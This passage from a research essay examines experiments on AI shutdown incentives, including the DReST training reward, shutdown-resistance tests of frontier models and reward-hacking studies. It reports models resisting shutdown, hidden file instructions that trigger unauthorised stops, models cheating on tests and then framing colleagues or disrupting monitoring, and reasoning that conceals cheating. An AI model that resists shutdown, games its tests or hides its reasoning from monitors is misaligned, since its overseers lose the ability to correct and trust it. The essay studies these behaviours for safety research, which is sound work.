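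In behavioural terms, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. Suppose an agent can write a report that scores 6 or 7 in a short run, or 8 or 10 in a long run. An agent with Preferences Only between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) always chooses the 7 over the 6 and the 10 over the 8, but chooses at random between the 7 and either of the long-run scores.

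Having no preference between two options is different from valuing them equally. If the agent valued the short 7 the same as both the long 8 and the long 10, it would also value the 8 and the 10 equally, which it does not. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, because no single scale of value covers both lengths. The theorem does not apply to such an agent.

### Why random choice should lead to a refusal to pay

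Thornley and colleagues argue that POST on its own does not determine whether an agent will resist shutdown, because capable agents never choose between trajectories of known length. An agent that resists might still have a 1% chance of shutting down immediately, and one that cooperates might have a 1% chance of staying on. Both options are lotteries over the same lengths with different probabilities, so POST does not imply that the agent would resist half the time.

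The argument also relies on a principle called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. For example, suppose an ice-cream shop spins a wheel to decide your flavour. If you lack a preference between the flavours, you will not pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. You will also refuse if biasing it means that some flavour you might get will be slightly worse.

In the example with the button, suppose that preventing a press takes effort and lowers the value of either result by 1. If the agent leaves the button alone, it has an even chance of 4 or 10, and if it prevents the press, it has a 10% chance of 3 and a 90% chance of 9. The averages are 7 and 8.4, so an ordinary agent prevents the press. Under the principle, a POST agent ignores the change in the odds and compares 4 with 3 and 10 with 9, so it leaves the button alone.

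The full argument also needs some technical conditions (for example, that the agent's preferences are not circular). And it assumes that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that the agent likes at least as much at every length and more at some length. Thornley and colleagues think this almost always holds, since resisting uses up time, energy or computing power. But some actions might both delay shutdown and help with the task. An agent that copies itself to more servers, for instance, might work faster and become harder to switch off.

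They give three reasons to expect capable agents to follow the principle. Violating it would be odd, because the agent would choose at random one day and give something up to change the odds the next. It would also be wasteful, because the agent could have shifted the odds without giving anything up, by choosing differently. Finally, training would discourage it. If an agent picks at random between two identical cups of coffee, its user probably does not care which one it brings and will not want it to bribe the barista to change the odds.

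The last reason is weak for the agents that Thornley and colleagues want to build. Those agents choose at random between a short run and a long one because they were trained to with a special reward, and their users may well care which they get. If the long run produces much better work, ordinary training would reward the agent for giving up a little to get the long run.

The refusal to give up value also leaves many choices unsettled, such as whether to take a step that loses 1 if shutdown comes early and gains 3 if it comes late. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, therefore use a stronger condition, which Thornley derived from POST and further assumptions. The agent adds together the values it would get at each length and ignores how its action changes their probabilities, so it plans as if it were certain that it could not affect its chances of shutdown.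 With the values above, 4 for early shutdown and 10 for late, the agent takes the step because 3 + 13 = 16 is more than 4 + 10 = 14. Preventing a press loses 1 in both cases and gives 3 + 9 = 12, so the agent does not prevent it.

### A reward that falls with repetition

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and colleagues designed a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row. Each play is a mini-episode, and the whole series is a meta-episode. In mini-episode i, collecting a coin of value c earns

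λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier mini-episodes in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of the chosen length, puts short and long trajectories on the same scale.

With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that always collects everything available earns the following, rounded to two decimal places:

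| Mini-episode | Always long | Long and short in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| Total | 3.70 | 4.11 |

The agent cannot alternate between lengths, because it does not remember earlier mini-episodes and they all look the same. The best it can do is choose each length with probability 0.5, which earns 4.01 on average. The advantage of choosing at random grows with the number of mini-episodes. Over 64 of them, it earns 66.9, compared with 18.8 for always choosing the same length.

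Two scores measure how closely an agent satisfies POST:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × E(C | l) / max E(C | l)

P(l) is the probability that the agent's trajectory has length l, and E(C | l) is the average value of the coins it collects in trajectories of that length. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, about 0.5 for a split of 89 to 11, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. An agent that splits evenly between long and short trajectories, and collects everything in the long ones and half of what it could in the short ones, has a usefulness of 0.75.

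Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximizes expected DReST reward over a series of two or more mini-episodes gets the maximum score on both measures. They also use "neutrality" to mean an agent's refusal to give anything up to influence when it is shut down, but a high Neutrality score does not show that an agent would refuse.

### Results on single grids

In their main gridworld, a mini-episode lasts four moves, or eight if the agent steps on a button that delays shutdown. The best coin within reach is worth 3 with the button and 2 without it. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten default agents, whose reward was the value of each coin they collected. All twenty used a version of REINFORCE with a table instead of a neural network, and trained for 131,072 mini-episodes. A method like Q-learning, the safely interruptible algorithm, would not have worked because its standard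 versions cannot learn to choose at random.

The default agents nearly always pressed the button and scored 0.20 on Neutrality and 0.94 on Usefulness. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, then collected the best coin for the length they had chosen. They scored 0.99 on Neutrality and 0.90 on Usefulness. Both groups learned to collect coins at about the same speed, since each mini-episode trains a DReST agent in Neutrality and Usefulness at once.

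The results were similar in eight other grids. In one, the most valuable coin was far away, and neither kind of agent learned to collect it. The DReST agents still scored high on Neutrality, so an agent can choose lengths at random without having learned the best policy.

The designer of a more realistic task may not know m, the most that an agent could achieve at each length. In a further experiment, Thornley and colleagues left m out and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality remained above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. A rough estimate of m may therefore be enough to keep an agent's choice of length random, though the agent might still choose one length much more often than the other.

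### Grids the agent has not seen

Training a separate agent on each grid can't show whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids of up to 5 by 5 cells and tested them on 200 others. They split the designs into training and test sets before adding rotated and reflected copies, so no test grid was a copy of a training grid. Each design has eight versions, so the 200 test grids contain 25 distinct layouts. Each agent trained for 100 million steps with PPO or A2C, and the scores are averages over five random seeds.

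| Agent | Neutrality on test grids | Usefulness on test grids |
|---|---|---|
| Default, PPO | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Default, A2C | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| DReST, PPO | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| DReST, A2C | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Quite different agents could have the same average Neutrality of 0.75. One might split its choices about 79 to 21 in every grid, while another might split them evenly in three quarters of the grids and make a fixed choice in the rest.

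The DReST agents were more useful than the default agents on new grids, which Cullen and colleagues did not expect. The default agents did better on the training grids, but their performance fell more on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random keeps an agent from learning the training grids too closely. But DReST also divides the value of each coin by m, which the default reward does not. This puts rich and poor grids on the same scale, which might improve learning by itself. Training a default agent with coins rescaled in the same way would help to separate the two explanations.

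The DReST agents overtook the default agents on test Usefulness within 10 million steps, even though repeating each grid 32 times could have made training much slower by showing the agent fewer different grids in the same number of steps. In an experiment with a small language model, DReST training reached fairly high Usefulness almost as quickly as default training but took significantly longer to reach the maximum.

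### Does a random choice show that a preference is missing?

An agent that chooses at random between earlier and later shutdown has no preference between them under the behavioural definition. But the safety argument also depends on what the agent will do when it can give something up to change the probability of each shutdown time. The agent never faces that choice in the gridworlds, because pressing the button fixes the length of the episode with certainty.

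The random choices have another possible explanation. An agent with ordinary preferences, whose only goal was to earn as much DReST reward as possible, would also choose at random, because that is the best policy for an agent with no memory. It would behave differently from a POST agent if chance affected the length of the trajectory. Suppose its trajectory would be long 10% of the time, and it could give up coins to raise this to 50%. Over 64 mini-episodes with λ = 0.9, the even split would raise its expected reward from 53.4 to 66.9, so it would give up as much as a fifth of its coins to delay its own shutdown in this way.

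Nothing shows that the trained agents have this goal, but the scores on deterministic grids cannot rule it out. The scores also do not show directly that an agent's preferences are incomplete. To show that, a single agent would have to choose at random between a short trajectory and each of two long ones, while reliably preferring one of the long ones to the other. Thornley and colleagues found these three choices in separate agents trained on different grids, and said they expected a single agent to make all of them. They also planned to test agents in grids where a button delays shutdown only some of the time.

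### Language models that can pay to delay shutdown

In their first test of this kind, Cullen and colleagues described a gridworld in words to the language model Llama-3.2-3B and offered it a way to gain time by influencing a human overseer. Models with default training chose this option on 91% of 100 prompts, and models with DReST training chose it on 47%. The lower figure is hard to interpret, because a model that had just learned to pick at random between two options would choose it about 50% of the time.

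In a June 2026 post, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Thornley, Cullen and their co-authors report a better test. They trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 questions. Each question offered a better and a worse result for both a short run and a long one, as in the report's example. They then asked 500 questions in which the model could pay to change the odds.

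In one question, the chance of early shutdown is 60%, and a speech will score 4 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. The model can spend effort to reduce that chance to 30%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. Spending the effort raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5 but lowers the score whether shutdown comes early or late, so a model that ignores the odds should not spend it.

| Model | Neutrality on new tasks | Average probability of paying | Questions where paying was the likeliest answer |
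|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 0.01 | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama, before DReST | 0.71 | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama, after DReST | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0% |

Both models moved well below 0.5, so DReST did more than make their answers random. But the theory predicts that a POST agent will never pay. By the team's definition, a model that pays with probability 0.3 lacks a preference, although under the theory it should prefer to refuse. The last column is more reassuring if the operator always takes the model's most likely answer than if the operator samples its answers.

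The models may also have learned something simpler, a general tendency to leave the default shutdown time alone, which would make them less likely to accept a lower score to change the odds. Before training, Qwen almost always asked for the longer run, and DReST taught it to keep the default in about half of cases. The team included a control in which changing the odds improved the score at each length, so a POST agent should change them. Qwen favoured the change, as the theory predicts. Llama remained reluctant, which fits the simpler explanation better.

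The speech question can't distinguish a POST agent from one that wants an even split, because neither would pay. A POST agent wouldn't pay to change the odds, and for the other agent, paying moves them from 60:40 to 30:70, which is further from even. A question that started at 90:10 and offered 50:50 for a small price would distinguish them, because only the agent that wants an even split would pay.

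### What the agent gives up

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents perform worse, but he does not question the step from random choice to a missing preference. In one of Cullen and colleagues' grids, the best coin is worth 2 in a short trajectory and 4 in a long one. A default agent collects 4, while a perfectly neutral agent averages 3. If the coin in the long trajectory were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51, but its Usefulness score would still be 1 because the score compares it only with other policies at the same trajectory length.

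He compares a neutral agent's reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that he will be better off not paying, whether or not he goes to jail. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the agent chooses what would be best for each length of time it might run, and ignores its own influence on how long it runs.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their Usefulness metric does not measure usefulness in the ordinary sense. Drawing on Thornley's earlier work, they reply that an agent outside the gridworld would not choose at random how long to run. It would plan as if its chances of shutdown were fixed, and people do useful work while treating many risks this way. This reply is good where the agent has little legitimate control over how long it runs, but it does not help where staying on is part of the job. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral delivery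 robot would not spend time recharging just to keep going. The team planned to measure ordinary usefulness in later experiments.

Whether this training is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thornley and colleagues think of POST as a second line of defence in case agents have bad goals. They argue that POST should be easier to train than good goals, because the condition is simple and a trainer can easily observe how long a trajectory lasts. They have not yet compared how easy the two are to train.

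### Shutdown requests to widely used models

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested how thirteen existing language models respond to shutdown. They gave the models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to shut down. Thorstad reports that they counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

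Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025), in *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?*, found that clearer instructions eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models. According to Thorstad, the resistance also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If the resistance had come from a drive for self-preservation, this information should have increased it.

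Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested a wider range of situations in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They take a recording of an AI agent at work, cut it off at one of ten points, insert one of six shutdown requests and ask a model to respond. The model can check a digital signature to find out whether the request comes from its authorised operator. They count postponing, refusing or carrying on with the task as non-compliance.

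The tests ran seven models on 50 recordings from each of three sources and produced 63,000 responses. Non-compliance averaged 0.8% on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% on real developers' conversations. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

Rates were mostly higher in earlier runs without the signature check. On the command-line tasks in those runs, Qwen's rate was 47.5%. Anthropic's Fable 5 had a rate of 23.0%, compared with 0% when it could check the signature. The later runs also named a trusted operator and reminded the model to verify the request, so the signature check alone may not explain the difference.

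A low rate is not always a good sign, because some of the models that complied most readily with real requests were also the easiest for an outsider to stop. Biyani and colleagues also hid 32 unauthorised shutdown requests in files that the agents read during their tasks. Without a signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none.

These results are better evidence about how models handle conflicting instructions than about Thornley's theorem. The theorem concerns an agent that compares what it can achieve if it stays on with what it can achieve if it shuts down. In both sets of tests, the model has an unfinished task from one instruction and a request to stop from another, but the tests don't vary how much it would gain by continuing. In Biyani and colleagues' analysis of stated reasons, 39% of non-compliant responses on the command-line tasks called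 the request suspicious, and 22% put the task first. A model could put the task first because it wants to stay on to achieve its goal, or because it gives more weight to its earlier instructions.

Doubts about authority cannot explain every case of non-compliance, because 61% of the non-compliant responses in the developers' conversations came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. To test the theory, an experimenter could keep the wording of the request fixed and vary the value of the unfinished work. If a model weighs staying on against shutting down, it should comply less often as that value rises. Running the same test before and after DReST training, which teaches a model to choose at random between short and long runs, would show whether the training makes the model more willing to stop when asked.

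## Where theory and experiment come apart across the cases

In all seven cases, including the shutdown experiments, researchers could not run exactly what the theory describes. Sometimes they used a different agent or environment, and sometimes they treated observable behaviour as a sign of something they could not observe.

| Case | Kind of claim | What researchers ran | What they replaced or assumed | What the result can and cannot show |
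|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | Guarantee about named algorithms in the limit of infinite time | Deep and tabular learners on the off-switch grid | Fixed learning rates and, in the deep version, a network for the table | Supports the mechanism behind the proof, but cannot confirm or refute the theorem |
| Changing one's own data | Possibility: an outer training loop can bring out far-sighted behaviour | Two unit tests and a simulated news feed | Users whose tastes shift by a fixed rule | Establishes that it can happen, but not how often it does in real systems |
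| Reward tampering | Argument that capable agents will take control of their reward | Block registers, camera grids and small language models | Trial-and-error learners for an agent that reasons about where reward comes from | Shows that training reinforces tampering within easy reach, but not that an agent would work it out in advance |
| Power-seeking | Theorem about optimal policies for most reward functions | Exact calculations on small grids | Independent random rewards and no learning | Shows what the definition implies, but nothing about trained agents |
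| Pessimism | Guarantee about an agent nobody can run | A quantile learner on a grid with cliffs | Uncertain Q-values for a set of world-models | Shows that a simple learner can behave similarly, but the proofs do not cover it |
| Assistance | Theorems about helping a human who is still learning | A recurrent network on a four-armed bandit | Short programs for humans | Agrees with the theory about repeated choices, but cannot address irreversible mistakes |
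| Shutdown timing | Proposal: agents that choose run lengths at random will not pay to change them | A special reward on grids, then on language models | Random choice as the sign of a missing preference | Shows that training makes paying rarer, but not yet why |

The power-seeking calculations stay closest to their theorem and had the least chance of contradicting it. An experimenter who keeps all of a theorem's assumptions is mostly checking the arithmetic. Dropping some of them allows a test of whether the conclusion still holds without them, rather than a test of the theorem itself, so it matters a lot which ones the experimenter drops.

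### Six recurring gaps

Many of the theorems concern optimal policies, but experimenters train agents that may be far from optimal. In one room of Leike and colleagues' gridworld suite, an opponent puts the reward in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent to neglect, so the agent should choose at random. Rainbow, the off-policy learner from the off-switch test, picks the action with the highest estimated value and has no direct way to randomise. It learned to walk into the wall until a random exploratory move took it towards a box. This worked reasonably well while such moves were common but poorly once their rate had fallen to 1%, so an experimenter who stopped training early would have got a different result.

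Theorems about most reward functions raise another problem, because an experimenter usually has to choose a single reward function. Suppose again that the direct route across the off-switch grid takes ten steps and the route over the button takes fourteen. If an interruption happens with probability p, the direct route has an average return of 40 − 140p and the detour has a return of 36, so the agent does better by pressing the button only if p is above about 3%. Leike and colleagues set p at 50%, which was sensible for testing how agents respond to an incentive but does not show how common such incentives are. Harris and Suo sampled many reward functions but trained no agents by trial and error, while the experiments that did train agents mostly used one reward function per environment.

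If the agent in a theory cannot be run, experimenters have to test a substitute, and their results are about that substitute. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* (2021), which summarises the pessimism project, says the team demonstrated that a pessimistic agent with a safe mentor can learn safely. One gridworld is enough to support a claim about what can happen, but the agent tested there acted on a quantile, which can overlook unlikely dangers. Results from a substitute are evidence about the original agent only if both have the property being tested, and the experimenter has to show that separately.

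An environment can also determine the result before training begins. Kumar and colleagues made this point about ordinary simulators, in which no action can tamper with the reward. The blog post *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* notes that some Super Mario environments have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code, which could in principle redefine the score. Most agents at the time could not exploit such bugs, so the post uses a grid with a reward function that the agent can modify. The grid borrows a mechanic from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which words in the environment describe some of the rules.

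Ease of testing also affects the choice of topics. Leike and colleagues left scalable oversight, reward learning and problems with several agents out of their suite because they found these harder to specify as gridworlds. That difficulty is unrelated to how important the topics are.

A measure can simply restate the theory, as it did in the power-seeking heat maps. The Neutrality score for shutdown timing comes close to doing the same, because the training reward directly favours a high score. The later questions about paying to delay shutdown were more informative because training had not directly rewarded the answers.

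A measure can also show an effect where there is none. Möhn, in *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, tested whether interruptions taught two algorithms to stay on the left in the cart-pole balancing task, interrupting them whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right. Möhn's first measure would have made even a perfectly interruptible agent look influenced. This could happen because an interrupted cart never spends time beyond the line, so any count of positions that includes that region will differ from an uninterrupted cart's, whatever the agent has learned.

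Möhn's environment also didn't match the theorem's assumptions. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, but here an interruption reset the cart and started a new episode. If the learner treats a reset as the end of all reward, moving right is worse, and even Q-learning should learn to avoid it.

A null result usually has several explanations. The first assistant trained to build houses in Minecraft built almost nothing, and researchers learned that the training was at fault only when they tried a better algorithm. A positive result can also have several explanations. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. Researchers had speculated that one high-scoring agent had learned to dig a tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball above it, where the ball clears many bricks quickly. In *TOYBOX*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018)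 rebuilt the game so that they could edit it, and gave two other trained agents walls in which a single brick blocked a tunnel. An agent that had learned to exploit tunnels should have hit that brick quickly wherever it was. Instead, one agent kept sending the ball to the right and the other to the centre. The earlier agent might still have learned the strategy, but a high score is not enough to show that it did.

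### Thirty people and four numbers

An experimenter who wants to create an incentive has to express it as a reward, which is easy to get wrong. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people an hour to train an agent in a tiny gridworld. They call the participants experts, though seven were undergraduates and passing a thorough course in reinforcement learning was enough to qualify.

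This world has food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it counts as hungry unless it ate on the previous step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6-by-6 grid, so Booth and colleagues cut it to 4-by-4 for the rest.

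A reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise was correct and easy to write down. Every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added other rewards or penalties. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward function. Of the 30 functions, 25 led to the intended behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of the participants had failed to encode the task.

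One participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both. The rewards were −1 for both, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone and 1 for neither. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

A rough calculation for the hardest layout of the smaller grid, in which food and water are nine steps apart, suggests that the agent earns more by staying at the water than by making trips to the food. Suppose the agent walks to the food, eats for nine steps, becomes thirsty and walks back. It earns 0.3 per step on the way there and 1 per step while eating, then loses 1 per step on the way back. Ignoring discounting, that totals about 9 × 0.3 + 9 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 2.7 over 27 steps, or 0.1 per step. Even this assumes good luck, because on about 61% of trips the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food. If it stays at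 the water, it earns 0.3 on each step when it is hungry but not thirsty, and loses 1 on each step when it is thirsty. If it is thirsty a tenth of the time, it averages 0.17 per step.

Most participants (83%) judged how good each state was in itself, and only about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid reward functions. Someone designing a test of tampering or shutdown could make the same mistake and then report that agents lack an incentive that the reward never created.

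The study also found that participants fitted their reward functions to a particular algorithm. For 22 of them, Booth and colleagues could compare the final reward function with others the same person had tried. They trained standard versions of three algorithms on all of these functions, in place of the participants' own algorithms and settings. In 15 cases (68%), an abandoned reward function clearly beat the final one with at least one algorithm. One participant's abandoned function scored about 138,000 over a training run with a version of the deep Q-network, while the final one scored about 1,000.

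The 68% figure depends on a broad definition of overfitting. Participants tried about four reward functions each and abandoned all but one, so with three algorithms there were roughly nine chances for an abandoned function to outperform the one they kept.

The evidence from computer experiments is stronger. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well Q-learning did with each, and repeated the ranking with different settings. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a Kendall correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. If we ignore ties, two randomly chosen reward functions were in the same order in both rankings only 53.5% of the time.

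Changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal, so some of the disagreement between those rankings may have nothing to do with learning. The learning rate doesn't affect which policy is optimal, yet the correlation between the rankings for two learning rates was only 0.11. For 107 reward functions tested with different algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. So if two algorithms behave differently in a safety test, the reward may suit one of them better.

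Leike and colleagues had similar trouble in their gridworlds. They needed "quite a bit" of tuning before their agents maximised even the visible reward, and they adjusted the setting that controls the randomness of A2C's choices between environments.

### How many runs are enough

Even with a valid reward function and a good measure, the result may vary by chance. Möhn at first concluded that interruptions noticeably influenced both algorithms, but withdrew this conclusion after repeating the comparison. The table shows how much interruptions changed the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of time on the right to time on the left. A value of −1 means that interruptions halved the ratio.

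| Comparison | Sarsa(λ) | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.11 | −1.77 |
| 2 | −2.61 | −0.97 |
| 3 | −2.60 | −0.18 |
| 4 | +1.51 | +1.77 |
| 5 | +1.66 | −1.39 |

The average change is −0.43 (standard error about 0.9) for Sarsa(λ), a variant of Sarsa, and −0.51 (standard error about 0.6) for Q-learning. So these data cannot show that interruptions had any effect, let alone that they affected the two algorithms differently.

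Stuart Armstrong and Patrick LaVictoire had also pointed out flaws in the method. In a second version with corrections and ten times as much data, Möhn found that interruptions moved the cart's average position left by 0.06 units with Sarsa(λ) and 0.09 with Q-learning. The measurements took a long time to stabilise. Möhn was unsure that the comparison was fair and reported "more questions than answers".

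Selecting the most striking result can exaggerate the difference between algorithms. Booth and colleagues found a reward function with which a deep Q-network scored 232,055 on average and A2C scored 107, each over 10 runs. Because they had picked it for its large difference, they repeated the test 30 more times. The midpoints of the new confidence intervals were about 139,000 for the deep Q-network and 15,000 for A2C. The difference was still statistically significant, but it had shrunk by nearly half.

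The new intervals were also about 88,000 wide. Booth and colleagues used a cautious method that assumes only that scores lie within fixed limits. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. For Q-learning they could do 1,000 runs, which gave intervals about 15,000 wide. A deep agent took between 3 and 11 minutes to train. Training one deep algorithm 10 times on all 5,196 reward functions, one run at a time, would take between 108 and 397 days, so they tested the deep algorithms on only 107 functions.

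A behaviour that never appears in a few runs may still be common. If it appears in none of n independent runs, its true rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at the 95% confidence level, which is 45% for five runs, 14% for 20 and 3% for 100.

The repetitions have to be separate training runs, because repeated tests of one agent show only how much that agent varies. Foley and colleagues ran each Breakout test 30 times but trained only two agents, so they have good evidence about those two agents' habits but little about how often training produces such habits.

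Language models cost more to train, and researchers often make very few runs. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained models on programming problems that they could also pass by cheating, then tested how they behaved in other situations. They used two random seeds per model in their main experiments with implanted knowledge of the cheats. In a test of whether one small model would frame a colleague, the first run misbehaved 65% of the time and the second 39%. In a test of whether it would disrupt monitoring, the first run misbehaved 4% of the time and the second 10%. With only one run, the researchers could have reached quite different conclusions about which kind of misbehaviour this training encourages, depending on which one it was.

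### Demonstrations with the behaviour built in

More runs would not answer the objection that some of these experiments were not worth doing. If an experimenter rewards an agent for misbehaving and it then misbehaves, we may not have learned anything.

An online exchange discussed a rejected grant proposal to train an agent on cart-pole with random jitter added to the pole. The jitter would increase when the agent did well and decrease when it did badly, so the agent might learn to fail on purpose until the game became easy and then collect more reward. A commenter with experience of reinforcement learning replied that such behaviour is common and expected. In one of the commenter's projects, a mistake in the reward had led an agent to kill itself to avoid further penalties, which seemed obvious in hindsight. The commenter suspected that the funder had rejected the proposal because a positive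 result would add little to the many known examples, but thought that more complex environments might still be interesting.

This is a good objection to the proposal as the applicant described it, but a small change would make the experiment more informative. Although the incentive would still be built in, the experiment would measure the discount factor at which trained agents begin to act on it. Suppose a round gives a reward of 6 at normal difficulty and 10 when the game is easy, and one deliberate failure gives no reward but makes the next three rounds easy. Failing loses 6 now and gains 4 in each of the next three rounds, so it is worthwhile if 4(γ + γ² + γ³) is more than 6, which is true for discount factors above about 0.69. An experimenter could train agents with many discount factors and see which ones fail on purpose. If only those at 0.95 or above did, for instance, training would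 be failing to produce the behaviour that the incentive favours between about 0.69 and 0.95.

Pan et al. (2021), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave agents flawed rewards and varied the agents' capabilities, including model capacity, the precision of their actions and the noise in their observations. More capable agents usually earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once its capability passed a threshold, and the true reward fell sharply. Knowing that the reward was flawed would not have been enough to predict that the change would be sudden. Gwern's *AI Risk Demos* suggests a similar experiment that varies the quality of a planning agent's model of the grid and the amount of computation it can use.

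Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute defend building misaligned models on purpose by comparing them to the organisms biologists study in place of harder subjects. They say a good model of this kind should show a behaviour that is both likely and potentially catastrophic, should develop it in a way that could plausibly happen in practice, and should be cheap to make. But they acknowledge that, unlike biologists, who can compare a mouse with a human, researchers can't yet compare these models with the dangerous future models they are meant to resemble.

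Their experiment shows that part of such a result is built into the setup. They left three ways to cheat in the programming environment, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests could check anything. In one setting, the prompt described the cheats but told the model not to use them. In another, the model first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents that described them. The reward depended mainly on passing the tests, so it isn't surprising that many of the models learned to cheat.

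It was an open question whether the cheating would spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic had reported that it did, in experiments with its own models and training methods. Golechha and colleagues repeated the work with open models and found some serious misbehaviour, but not consistently. In two of the four models, the artificial documents alone raised the overall misbehaviour score before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen. One of the largest models behaved significantly better after training in a setting that combined the documents with the prompt.

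Adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model had an unexpected result. The model still cheated, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

The researchers made the programming problems harder and encouraged exploration until the models cheated reliably, so a sceptic could fairly object to using the experiment to estimate how common cheating is. The objection matters less for what cheating leads to. The results on that question were inconsistent, and possible explanations include the size of the models and their having memorised the cheats.

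The two sides are partly judging different experiments. The sceptics are right that it is unsurprising when an agent takes an easily available reward. A demonstration becomes useful when the experimenter varies something without knowing in advance how the agent's behaviour will change, although it still shows little about how often the experiment's conditions occur outside the laboratory.

### Designs that made results informative

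The more convincing experiments compared algorithms for which the theory makes opposite predictions. If both agents had ignored the off-switch, the cause could have been poor exploration, a badly chosen reward or a faulty measure. These problems would often affect both agents in the same way, so they are less likely to explain why one agent disables the switch and the other does not. The comparison is stronger if the algorithms differ in only one respect, like the two versions of Sarsa that Langlois and Everitt tested. Krueger and colleagues used the same approach in their two controls for far-sighted behaviour.

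A positive control is a case in which the behaviour should appear if the experiment works. In the camera grid, the positive control was ordinary training, which showed that agents could learn to block the camera.

Without such a control, it's easy to misread a low score. Golechha and colleagues' two GPT-OSS models never learned to cheat in the setting that relied only on artificial documents, so good behaviour by those models elsewhere would not show that cheating fails to spread. The researchers also trained models in the same environment with the cheats disabled, as a negative control. In their smallest model, this training alone slightly increased misbehaviour, so cheating could explain only part of the increase in the cheating models.

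The best protection against a mistaken reward is to calculate the optimal policy before training. Booth and colleagues discovered this way that 16 of their 30 participants had specified the wrong task. The calculation also takes little compute on a small grid. The off-switch environment has at most 100 cells, and the program needs to track only the agent's position, whether it has pressed the button and whether an interruption has begun, which makes at most 400 states. As Foley and colleagues point out, such a calculation is rarely possible for complex games.

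When experimenters can't compute an exact solution, they can start the agent with the behaviour in question and see whether further training removes it. Farquhar and colleagues did this in the camera grid, where MONA unlearned a policy that always blocked the camera. The same method would help with the control panel at the end of the six-move ledge, which an exploring agent would almost never reach. The experimenter could write the correct values for those six moves into the agent's table, then train the agent for another 1,000 episodes. If the agent kept using the panel, the earlier null result was probably due to a lack of exploration.

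## How theorists and engineers divide the work

When an experimenter replaces the agent in a theorem with one that a computer can run, someone has to decide whether the replacement still tests the theorem. That requires understanding both the proof and the program, and in these projects one person often understood the proof and another the program.

### Who could approve a substitute

Michael Cohen designed the pessimistic agent but only advised the volunteers who built the version that ran. They could choose a quantile to stand in for his set of world-models, but he was better placed to judge which guarantees no longer held after the change. AI Safety Camp's published summary does not include such an assessment.

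Chan's supervisor, Hadfield-Menell, had helped write the original theory of assistance games and had suggested the new project, so the two could settle such questions directly. They also had more freedom than the camp team because the new game was their own and nobody had proved anything about it yet.

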